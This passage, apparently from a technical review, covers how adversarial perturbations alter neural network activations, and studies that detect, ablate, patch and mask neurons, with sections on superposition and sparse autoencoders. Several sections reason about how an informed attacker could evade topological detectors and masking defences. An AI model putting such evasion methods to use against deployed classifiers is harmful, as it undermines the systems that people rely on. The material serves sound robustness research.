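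The scores are probably too high. The difference in edge counts appears only when $\lambda$ is near 0.1. At $\kappa = 0$, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 reduced the best rule's accuracy from 96.9% to 81.6%. Gebhart and Schrater report no separate set of attacked images for choosing $\lambda$, so the best figures come from a value chosen on the test data. The 450 attacked images also come from only 50 originals, so the nine versions of each digit are not independent tests.

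### More edges, but not the target's edges

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) used the graphs to study what attacks do. They added PGD and two more datasets, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Depending on the network, 80% to 100% of attacked images produced subgraphs with more edges than their clean versions did.

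Gebhart and colleagues concluded that attacks alter the structure that the original image activates instead of adding the target class's usual structure. If attacks added that structure, the extra edges should also appear in subgraphs from clean images of the target class, but the researchers found no such pattern.

A second experiment supports this. A classifier was trained only on clean images to predict an image's class from its subgraph. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, it recovered the true class of 70.3% to 83.4% of attacked images, although the original network misclassified all of them. The subgraphs of attacked images therefore retain much of the information about the original class.

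This can be consistent with evidence that attacked inputs join the wrong class in late layers, despite the apparent conflict. The subgraphs span the whole network, and clean and attacked versions of an input remain similar through many of its layers. If only the last few layers resemble the wrong class, the rest of the graph can still indicate the right one. Counting the extra edges separately for each layer would test this explanation.

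Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022) also found that attacked inputs spread their activity more widely. In *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, they built a graph for each input. Clean inputs relied more on a core of "highway edges", while attacked inputs gave more diffuse graphs that used edges training had left under-optimised. Their poster, *Detecting by Dissecting*, presents two detectors, one based on the raw graph and one on the persistence diagram, and reports that both beat the baselines.

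### One graph for a set of images

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019), in *What does it mean to learn in deep networks?*, built their graphs from correlations, so their method comes closer to measuring which neurons are active together. They recorded the neurons' activations over a set of images and joined two neurons if their correlation exceeded a threshold $T$. Lowering $T$ makes the graph denser. At each density, they counted the cavities, which include rings like the one in the example above and hollow shapes in higher dimensions.

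Their supplement follows this process in LeNet, a small early convolutional network trained on MNIST. Among a few selected neurons, two-dimensional cavities form at $T = 0.8$ and a three-dimensional cavity forms at $T = 0.63$, which new edges have filled by $T = 0.5$. Plotting the number of cavities against the density gives a curve for the whole set of images.

Corneanu and colleagues first used these curves to study training. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the peak moved towards sparser graphs until epoch 80, after which test accuracy fell slightly. They proposed stopping training at that point. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* later used persistent homology for the same purpose.

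Corneanu and colleagues then compared the curves for clean and attacked images. The curves differed in both LeNet and VGG16, and they treat this difference as a way to detect an attack. For VGG16, the supplement shows the two curves but doesn't name the attack or give a detection rate or false-alarm rate. It is also hard to judge how large a difference should count as suspicious without curves from several clean sets.

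These results suggest that an attack changes the pattern of correlations and not only the strength of responses, since halving every activation would leave the graph unchanged. But the curves don't identify the neurons whose correlations changed. They also describe a whole set of images, so one attacked image among 999 clean ones would barely change the correlations. Gebhart and Schrater's detector could still examine that image by itself.

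Computational demands limit both approaches. Corneanu and colleagues needed about 5 minutes to count the one-dimensional cavities in a 1,820-node graph of VGG16, and about 20 minutes to count cavities of up to three dimensions. Gebhart and Schrater warned that their algorithms might not scale even to CIFAR-10. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise lists restriction to small numbers of neurons among the typical limitations of current topological methods.

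### An attacker who knows about the detector

Neither Gebhart and Schrater nor *Rare Events, Real Signals* tested an attacker who tried to avoid detection as well as fool the classifier, and the supplement by Corneanu and colleagues describes no such test. Gebhart and Schrater wrote that they could not envision an attack with full knowledge of the network that would significantly weaken their detector. They also note that earlier detectors had failed against informed attackers, and that changing the Carlini–Wagner loss can defeat detectors that withstand the standard version.

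The same approach might work here. The number of surviving edges depends on the activations, so an attacker could add a penalty for strong edges that clean images don't produce. FGSM on the spiking network already requires an approximate gradient through the spikes. An attacker could use that gradient to lower the detector's score as well, because co-firing is a count of spikes.

An attacker might not need a new loss. At $\kappa = 0$, Gebhart and Schrater's best rule missed 10 of the 450 attacked images, or 2.2%. Many perturbations of the same image can fool a classifier, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could generate 50 and submit one that passes. If each had an independent 2.2% chance of passing, at least one would pass about two times in three. The real chance could be much lower, since the detector may catch every perturbation of some images, but the published tests can't rule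 out this attack.

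## Do the changed groups cause the wrong answer?

A change under attack isn't necessarily a cause of the error. Ablation and activation patching test for causes by altering neurons directly.

### Large changes with small effects

Take four invented neurons that feed the class scores directly, and an attack that makes the network label a cat "dog". Each neuron adds to dog's lead over cat by its activation multiplied by a weight difference (its weight to "dog" minus its weight to "cat"). The four contributions sum to −0.90 on the clean image, so "cat" wins, and to 1.04 on the attacked one, so "dog" wins. The last two columns show the lead on the attacked image if we set one neuron to zero or return it to its clean value:

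| Neuron | Clean activation | Attacked activation | Weight difference | Lead with neuron at zero | Lead with neuron at clean value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 10 | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| K | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | −4.96 | −0.96 |
| L | 2 | 2 | −3.25 | 7.54 | 1.04 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.46 | 1.04 |

J changes twelve times as much as K, but J's fall moves the lead by only 0.06, while K's rise moves it by 2. Returning K to its clean value restores the label "cat", while returning J to its clean value leaves the label at "dog". A ranking by size of change would still put J first.

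The effect of a change in an earlier layer depends on the later layers, which can cancel, discard or amplify the change. The neurons that changed without apparent effect in Cantareira and colleagues' digit network may resemble J.

### Ablation

Ablation switches neurons off:

1. Run the network on a set of images and record its predictions.
2. Run it again with the group's activations fixed at zero, or at their average over many images.
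3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the predictions.

The group is necessary for the network's correct answers on clean images if switching off the group makes the network lose them. It is sufficient if the network keeps those answers when the researcher switches off every other neuron in the layer.

Results on attacked images are harder to interpret, because ablation can correct an error without revealing its cause. Setting M to zero restores "cat" even though the attack never changed M, because M always gives "dog" some support and removing that support outweighs the attack's effect. Ablation can also miss a cause, because another neuron may have the same function. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that some of a network's representations are redundant, which protects the network against damage.

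Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, combined ablation with a search for groups of neurons. They tested no adversarial attack, so their results concern clean images only. They trained three copies of a small network, one each on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. For each copy, they used UMAP to place 17,280 neurons on a map according to their responses to 9,984 test images. They then coloured the map by three measures: how active a neuron was on an example of a class, how selective it was for the class, and how much its ablation affected accuracy on the class. Selectivity was

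$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{other}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest average activation on any class and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its average over the other classes.

The three colourings picked out different regions. For example, the neurons most active on a pair of trousers were not necessarily the most selective for trousers or the ones whose removal most changed accuracy on trousers. Some ablations raised accuracy on a class. Meyes and colleagues conclude that none of the three measures is enough to establish a neuron's importance.

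They also switched off a random half of the neurons in a layer, because switching off fewer made little difference. In the network for Japanese characters, switching off one such half of the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 percentage points on one class and 0.4 on another. But they never switched off any of the populations they had seen on the map, so the experiments don't show whether the neurons in a population work together.

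A later study, *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026), suggests that activation is a poor basis for choosing what to ablate. The researchers grouped ResNet-50's channels by their contributions to the output. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these groups identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than an analysis of activations did, and the researchers had to remove fewer channels to destroy recognition of a class.

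### Activation patching

Activation patching tests the change itself, by copying activations from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the clean image and store the activations.
2. Run the attacked image and record the class scores.
3. Run the attacked image again, replacing the group's activations with the stored clean ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.

Let $\ell$ be the true class's score minus the wrong class's score. The patch effect is

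$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{attacked}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it recovers the whole gap, but it can also fall outside this range, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In the example, patching K gives 1.03 because the patch leaves in place the fall in J, which slightly favours "cat". Patching J gives −0.03, and patching L or M gives 0 because the attack didn't change those neurons.

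Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the attacked run into the clean one. The two directions answer different questions from each other and from ablation:

| Intervention on the group | Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate it on clean images | The right answer disappears | The network needs the group to be right |
| Ablate it on attacked images | The error disappears | The error needs the group's activity, but perhaps not its change |
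| Copy clean values into the attacked run | The error disappears | The change in the group is necessary for the error |
| Copy attacked values into the clean run | The error appears | The change in the group is sufficient for the error |

If patching a group doesn't correct the answer, the group may still contribute to the error. Suppose an attack raises the activations of two neurons, and either increase alone is enough to produce "dog". Restoring one neuron leaves the error in place, so neither seems to matter until the researcher restores both. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore looks for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

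Patching is slow because it takes one run for every neuron or group. A faster approximation, attribution patching, multiplies each neuron's change by the gradient of the score with respect to that neuron. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The approximation would be exact in the four-neuron example because the scores are weighted sums. It can be inaccurate in a deep network, so researchers can use it to choose candidates and then patch those directly.

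### Would other neurons have done as well?

If no connections bypass a layer, patching the entire layer always restores the clean output, because the later layers then receive the same input as they did for the clean image. Larger groups therefore tend to recover more, so a result for 50 neurons means little until the researcher has also patched random sets of 50 from the same layer. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which patches in both directions to study the detection of machine-written text, includes a random baseline of this kind.

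Random groups may still be a weak comparison if their activations are small. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, used stricter controls. They studied speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, rather than an attack, in a network that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene. They measured how much of the accuracy lost to speckle (as a correlation with the true scene) each patch recovered:

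| Neurons restored to clean values | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle | −2.5% |
| 64 first-layer neurons that speckle changes most | 29.1% |
| 64 first-layer neurons ranked by attribution | 44.7% |
| 64 random first-layer neurons (three sets) | 0.2% to 5.1% |

The neurons that respond most selectively to the noise are therefore useless for repairing its effects. Restoring the neurons that change most helps, but less than restoring neurons chosen by also taking the gradient into account. Singh and Krishna then copied in clean activations from a different scene, scaled to change the layer's output by the same amount as those from the right scene. Activations from the right scene recovered 44.4% of the loss, while those from the wrong scene made it worse by 20.2%. The benefit therefore comes from the information in the activations and not from the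 size of the edit. A researcher studying attacks could copy in activations from a clean image of another cat, to test whether a patch restores the original image's content or only adds evidence for "cat".

The replacement value can also affect the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) studies interventions that put a network into states it never reaches by itself. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie unusually far from normal ones, since a large effect may then come from a circuit that ordinary inputs don't use. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that circuits of image-classifier filters identified by patching with zeros or averages often failed when other replacement values were allowed. A researcher who gets the same result with zeros, averages and clean values can be more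 confident in it.

An intervention used as a repair must also preserve correct answers on clean images. Suppose ablating a group corrects the network's answers on 30% of attacked images but causes errors on 20% of clean ones. If 1% of inputs are attacks, then among 10,000 inputs the ablation corrects 30 answers and causes 1,980 errors.

### Masking neurons by class

Researchers have also intervened on neurons while a network processes attacked images, though they have mostly chosen those neurons by importance rather than by similar activation profiles. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) does this as a defence that needs no retraining. It first ranks the neurons in one layer by their importance to each class, using either of two methods.

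The leave-one-out ranking removes one neuron at a time. If $s_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $s_c^{(-j)}(x)$ is the score without neuron $j$, the neuron's importance is the average of

$$s_c(x) - s_c^{(-j)}(x)$$

over training images of class $c$. The other ranking uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It ranks neurons by how closely their activations follow the match between each image and the class name. This takes about 2 minutes for 512 neurons instead of 28, but it removes no neurons, so it measures similarity and not effect.

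With these rankings, the researchers compared successful and failed attacks on five CIFAR-10 classifiers, all of which had undergone adversarial training. The attack was PGD with 50 steps. The average changes in activation were:

| Neurons | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Important to the true class | −33% | −48% |
| Important to the wrong class predicted | +33% | (none) |
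| Important to other classes | +0.2% | −4% |
| Important to no class | −0.2% | −12% |

In a failed attack, no wrong class's score rises on average. If the score for "cat" falls from 10 to 5 and the score for "dog" falls from 4 to 2, the network still predicts "cat".

The averages for failed attacks don't hold for every classifier. In two of the five, the neurons of other classes became *more* active, by 5% and 13%. In the second, failed attacks looked like weaker versions of successful ones. In three classifiers, the activity of the true class's neurons fell further in failed attacks than in successful ones, so even a large fall isn't enough to cause an error. The comparison is also between different images, and those that withstand an attack may have started with more activity to lose.

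The pattern for successful attacks is partly built in, as it was for the plane that Li and colleagues' classifier labelled a car. Masking tests more than this, because it intervenes:

1. The network classifies the image with a little random noise added, which gives a provisional label.
2. It processes the image again without the noise, keeping almost only the neurons most important to the provisional label.
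3. The later layers compute the final answer from the neurons that remain.

The first row for each dataset below is the classifier without the defence, and all figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and neurons kept | Clean | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, all 640 | 85.36 | 56.17 | 56.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 at random | 85.33 | 56.20 | 56.15 |
| CIFAR-10, top 50 by CLIP | 84.98 | 60.26 | 57.46 |
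| CIFAR-10, top 50 by leave-one-out | 85.17 | 59.61 | 57.88 |
| ImageNet, all 2,048 | 64.10 | 34.62 | 34.62 |
| ImageNet, top 750 by CLIP | 62.50 | 36.42 | 35.30 |
| ImageNet, top 750 by leave-one-out | 64.10 | 37.36 | 35.48 |

The random masks are the most useful control. They give no protection, so the gain depends on which neurons the mask keeps. But they also preserve clean accuracy almost perfectly while removing 92% of the layer, so the layer must be highly redundant. Preserving clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that the 50 "important" neurons are special.

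The gain is also small. Attacks lower the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by about 29 points, and masking by the CLIP ranking restores 1.3 of them under all nine attacks. If the provisional label is wrong, the mask keeps the wrong class's neurons and can't correct the error. Masking by the *true* label would avoid this problem but leak the answer, since keeping only the "cat" neurons might make the network classify any image as a cat. A researcher who tried it would have to apply the same mask to dog images and count how many were classified as cats.

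### An attacker who knows about the mask

The last column of the table shows results from the adaptive test, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all nine attacks. Three attacks target the defended classifier directly, and one of these averages gradients over 20 runs to cancel out the random noise. The other six target the undefended classifier and reuse the resulting images against the defended one, because an attack that fools the undefended network will often make the provisional label wrong.

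These reused attacks were the stronger ones. With the CLIP ranking on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack against the defended classifier left 60.26% accuracy, while one reused attack left 57.53%. Without the noise in the first step, accuracy under the nine attacks was 56.12%, the same as for the undefended classifier. Noise without masking gave only 56.14%, so the defence needs both noise and masking.

Three earlier defences did worse in the same test, changing accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 points on three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One of the figures for masking seems too high. The reported accuracy for the leave-one-out ranking is 57.88% under all nine attacks together, but the detailed results list 57.32% under one of them alone. Unless the two figures come from separate runs with different noise, the gain is at most 1.2 points rather than 1.76.

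The test also leaves out a natural attack that accounts for the added noise. The six reused attacks target a network without it, but an attacker could average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image to find a perturbation that makes the provisional label wrong despite the noise.

### Patching GoogLeNet

In a 2024 Stanford student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu patched individual neurons in GoogLeNet under attack. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network that Massif and Bluff examine. Rathi and Yu attacked 256 ImageNet images with ten-step PGD, each towards a random wrong class. The network classified 74.22% of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. For every image, Rathi and Yu patched each convolutional filter in turn and computed the patch effect.

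On each image, one neuron had a much larger patch effect than the rest. In Rathi and Yu's example, its effect was 0.208, compared with an average of 0.002. Over all the images, the best neuron recovered about a fifth of the gap between the clean and attacked scores. Rathi and Yu conclude that a single neuron or a small circuit contains the adversarial effect, but this is too strong because about four-fifths of the gap remains. They also tested whether the highest patch effects were above zero. That test is circular, since the highest of thousands of values will nearly always be positive.

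The best neuron varied from image to image:

| Images | Different best neurons |
| --- | --- |
| 256 images, random target classes | 184 |
| One image, 256 target classes | 54 |
| 256 images, one target class | 87 |

The choice therefore depends on both the original image and the target class, and Rathi and Yu found no universal "attack neuron". This limits patching as a defence. To calculate the patch effect, a researcher needs the true label and the target label. When an attack succeeds, the target label is the network's answer, but the defender is still trying to find the true label. The patch also requires activations from the clean image, which a defender doesn't have.

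Even knowing both labels might not be enough to predict the best neuron. Rathi and Yu never attacked many images of one class towards the same target, so it is unclear whether, for example, all pandas attacked into armadillos share a best neuron. If they do, researchers could at least list the best neuron for each pair of classes, although ImageNet has 999,000 such pairs.

Of the 256 best neurons, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Patching one neuron at a time could miss the attack's effects in earlier layers, because the perturbation there affects many neurons a little and restoring one leaves the rest disturbed. Patching several neurons together would be a better test of those layers. Rathi and Yu searched for connected circuits, dropping any neuron with a patch effect below 0.1. Most of these circuits had two or three neurons, nearly all in the last 20 layers, and recovered about 0.26 of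 the gap on average. But a search that drops neurons one at a time would miss a large set of early neurons with tiny individual effects.

### Damping many neurons at once

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the early layers help cause the wrong answer in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. The paper scores each neuron by its activation times its gradient and lists those that rank high on attacked images but not on clean ones. These resemble Massif's emphasized neurons, except that the score includes an estimate of each neuron's effect. The paper's defence, NeuroShield-ViT, multiplies the listed neurons' activations by a small factor such as 0.1.

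On 100 ImageNet classes, damping neurons raised one transformer's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 11.7% to 71.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Damping neurons in the first layer alone was enough for high accuracy, but damping only the last few layers left accuracy near zero. In the setting with the most neurons, halving their activations gave 74% accuracy, while setting them to zero gave 28%.

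The neurons also seem to apply to other classes. Using a list drawn up from ten classes raised accuracy under PGD on the 100-class set to 60.0%. Islam and colleagues take this as a sign that the list captures something fundamental about the network's weakness. This result is hard to reconcile with the GoogLeNet project, where the best neuron changed with almost every image.

Another explanation is that PGD fits its perturbation so closely to one exact network that almost any disturbance of the first layer makes the perturbation ineffective. The FGSM results fit this explanation. FGSM takes a single step, so its perturbation is less closely fitted to the network, and the ten-class list left accuracy under FGSM almost unchanged, at 67.7% compared with 68.0%. Islam and colleagues do not report a comparison with random neurons, which could distinguish the two explanations. If damping equally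 many random first-layer neurons also restored accuracy, the recovery would not depend on the listed neurons in particular. They also do not report an attack computed against the defended network.

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly et al., 2025) compared ways of treating the neurons that a PGD attack changed most in speech models. Replacing their activations with clean or denoised ones balanced protection and normal performance better than setting them to zero. This fits the difference between K and M in the four-neuron example. Removing a neuron also removes its normal contribution, while restoring it undoes only the attack's change.

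## Is the single neuron the right unit to group?

In Rathi and Yu's patching experiments, restoring the best single neuron recovered only about a fifth of the gap between the clean and attacked scores. One possible reason is that attacks change features that don't correspond to single neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as stripes. One neuron may respond to several unrelated features, as one InceptionV1 neuron does to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a network may spread one feature over many neurons.

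### Two neurons, three features

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features. One unit of each feature changes the activations by these amounts:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Stripes | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each of the three rows is a feature's direction in activation space and has a Euclidean length of 1, so an attack that adds one unit of stripes moves the activations as far as one that adds one unit of fur. But a study that lists neurons whose activation changes by at least 0.9 would detect the fur and miss the stripes. Neuron 1's rise of 0.6 is also ambiguous, since 0.6 units of fur would produce it too.

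The problem grows with the size of the layer. If a network spreads a feature evenly over 100 neurons, one unit of the feature changes each neuron by only 0.1. If each neuron also varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, no single neuron would stand out. But projecting the activations onto the feature's direction gives a change of 1 with the same standard deviation of 0.2, so the attack would be obvious.

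Averaging over a group can also reveal many small changes, if the affected neurons are in the same group and their activations change in the same direction. But neurons that share one feature may differ in their other features, and so have different activation profiles. A clustering algorithm that puts each neuron in only one group may then separate them.

### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives them directions that aren't all at right angles. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few features are active at once, but the features interfere with one another. Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ its strength. Projecting the activations $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

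$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is the interference. In the example, one unit of stripes looks like 0.6 units of fur and 0.8 units of wheels.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but it leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition might be their main cause. Networks can learn negative biases that cancel ordinary interference between features, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up. Suppose a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and a bias cancels interference of up to 0.3. An ordinary image that fully activates three of the 50 produces interference of 0.3, which the bias cancels. An attack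 that raises all 50 by 0.2 produces interference of 1, and 0.7 remains after the bias is applied.

To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, apart from a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Superposition and vulnerability therefore affected each other in these toy networks, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network.

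Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a setting where the directions are known. Each class has a list of weights in the final layer, and this list is the class's direction. Forcing the network through a narrow layer first makes the directions overlap. In a linear toy network, the perturbation that best moves an input from class $j$ to class $k$ is

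$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class directions. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this optimum. That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula is simply the gradient of a linear network and would hold without any overlap. It is more telling that 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example once the layer was wide enough to give every class a separate direction.

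They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a layer of two to ten neurons before the class scores. With two neurons, the overlaps between class directions predicted how strongly an attack pushed towards each of the eight classes other than its source and target (a correlation of 0.89). With ten neurons, the correlation was 0.16.

Interference therefore shapes these attacks, but it did not determine how often they succeeded:

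| Neurons in the narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Cutting the overlap to a fifth barely improved accuracy under attack. The network with more overlap kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy, 20% compared with 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue from the flat accuracy that vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. The result also suggests that interference between classes in the last layer isn't the main source of vulnerability in these networks, though earlier layers may contain plenty of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not necessary.

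### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), that networks rely on patterns people don't notice. These patterns predict the class well on clean images, but a small perturbation can reverse them. In one experiment, they attacked images and labelled each with the wrong class the attack was aiming for. A network trained on these images learned to classify clean images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful patterns.

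The two accounts explain an emphasized neuron differently. If an attack makes a neuron for scales respond to a panda, the neuron may be detecting a real but faint pattern that usually accompanies scales, or, under superposition, it may respond only because other features interfere with it. The 2019 experiment is consistent with both explanations, because Gorton and Lewis can also account for it by proposing that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful circuits.

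Both accounts may be partly right. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, so it has fewer to represent. His toy data had 30 strong features with a maximum value of 6 and 70 weak ones with a maximum of 0.2. At every sparsity level he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even where the standard network kept all 100.

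This result is unsurprising given the set-up. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input's size, which works out at about 1 or more. That is at least five times the largest value of any weak feature, so an attack could swamp a weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring it. In real images, a fragile pattern may be important for accuracy, so the network would lose more by ignoring it.

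### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons mix features, a researcher can try to separate the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For activations $h$, it computes

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz.$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of learned feature $i$, column $i$ of $D$ is its direction, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

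$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise active features. Another type, the TopK autoencoder, instead keeps a fixed number of features active. An ideal autoencoder for the two-neuron layer would learn three features, and the stripes attack would raise one of them by 1. Researchers could then build activation profiles for the learned features and group those.

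Gorton and Lewis also used autoencoders to look for superposition in ResNet18. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions should also be easier to reconstruct, and Stevinson and colleagues found more interference with fewer dimensions in their experiments.

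An autoencoder trained on clean images might also fail to represent an attack. Stevinson and colleagues checked this in the image half of CLIP by replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. Accuracy on successfully attacked images rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in three of the four layers tested, and to 11% in the last layer, so the reconstructions preserve most of the attack's effect. Their later comparison of features was only exploratory.

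### Do the learned features stay stable?

Tests on language models give reasons for caution. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025; a different Li from the first author of the neuron vulnerability study) changed one token in short texts such as news titles and reviews. A token is a word or part of a word. They compared the most active learned features before and after the change. In their main experiment, the two sets shared only about 20% to 30% of their features after a token change chosen to disrupt them. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73%, but never switched off the individual, highly active features they tracked.

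The language models' own activations seemed more stable. Simple classifiers trained on these activations still recognised the topic or sentiment after the adversarial changes, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But this comparison favours the original activations. A classifier can succeed if one broad distinction survives, while the overlap score counts every change among the most active features. The classifiers also combine all the neurons in a layer, so their stability doesn't show that single neurons are stable. Computing the same overlap score for the most active neurons would be a fairer test.

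Adding harmless words can also deactivate learned features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reasoned that "yellow shovel" should keep the features active for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Autoencoders with enough features behaved roughly like this on artificial data. In language models, adding adjectives deactivated some of the noun's features, and the changes did not match human judgements of how much the meaning had changed. A TopK autoencoder can't pass this test because every new active feature must displace another. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tries to make TopK features more reliable under paraphrase by adding a term for stable rankings to the training objective.

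Unfamiliar inputs can activate extra features without any attack. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on stories without typos. When they then put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. Gorton and Lewis found a much larger increase under PGD, but a rise in the count alone can't identify an attack.

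Learned features can still be useful for interventions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) suppressed 495 of 49,152 features to defend against typographic attacks, which add misleading text to the picture. This beat the best earlier defence on one benchmark and was competitive with it on two others. It lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Combining the two defences gave the best results on all three benchmarks. Because the added text is visible, the result may not carry over to small perturbations.

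### Which neurons are on?

A simpler alternative is to keep the neurons but record only whether each one is on. A ReLU neuron acts as a gate that is open when its output is above zero. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) compares the patterns of open and closed gates in standard and adversarially trained networks.

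They used a special design in which one part of the network sets the gates and another part computes the answer through them. For convolutional versions trained on MNIST digits, they counted how many images of each class opened each gate, then scored the overlap between classes, with 100 for identical patterns. Each cell gives the score on clean images, followed by the score under PGD:

| Digits compared | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
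| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 59.7 → 78.1 | 66.2 → 70.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 63.7 → 82.7 | 71.9 → 74.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 80.7 → 82.4 | 84.7 → 86.9 |

Attacks made the classes' gating patterns more similar in both networks. Rao and colleagues conclude that similarity increases more in standard networks. This holds for most pairs of digits, but not for 2 and 3.

The comparison also mixes successful and failed attacks. Under PGD, the standard network classified 0.05% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 78.9%. The smaller change in the second network may therefore mostly reflect failed attacks. Comparing only successful attacks would show whether its gates still change less when the attack changes its answer.

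In fully connected versions, the part that sets the gates is linear, so each gate has a flat boundary in the space of possible images. An image's Euclidean distance from that boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the gate. In the adversarially trained networks, many of the boundaries lay farther from the images, and attacks flipped fewer gates. Rao and colleagues also masked gates and concluded from the loss of accuracy that gates with distant boundaries are important for robustness.

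Gating patterns can serve as activation profiles of ones and zeros. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which doesn't study attacks, clusters neurons this way and offers a check on the number of clusters. If a cluster's average gate for an input is far from both 0 and 1, some of its neurons are on while others are off, and the method probably needs more clusters. But gates don't record changes in activation strength. If the two neurons in the earlier example start at (1, 1), the stripes attack moves them to (1.6, 1.8) and flips neither gate.

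### Why keep neurons?

Grouping neurons doesn't require a second model, such as the autoencoder used to learn features. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights can learn different features, as Suresh and colleagues point out, although the two sets of features tend to span a similar space. A group of learned features might therefore disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder, even though the network under study hasn't changed.

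Neurons are also easier to intervene on, because ablating one leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Editing a learned feature usually means passing the activations through the autoencoder, and its reconstruction errors can affect the answer. In the CLIP test, reconstructing the last layer lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%, even with no features edited. One remedy is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit, so only the chosen feature changes.

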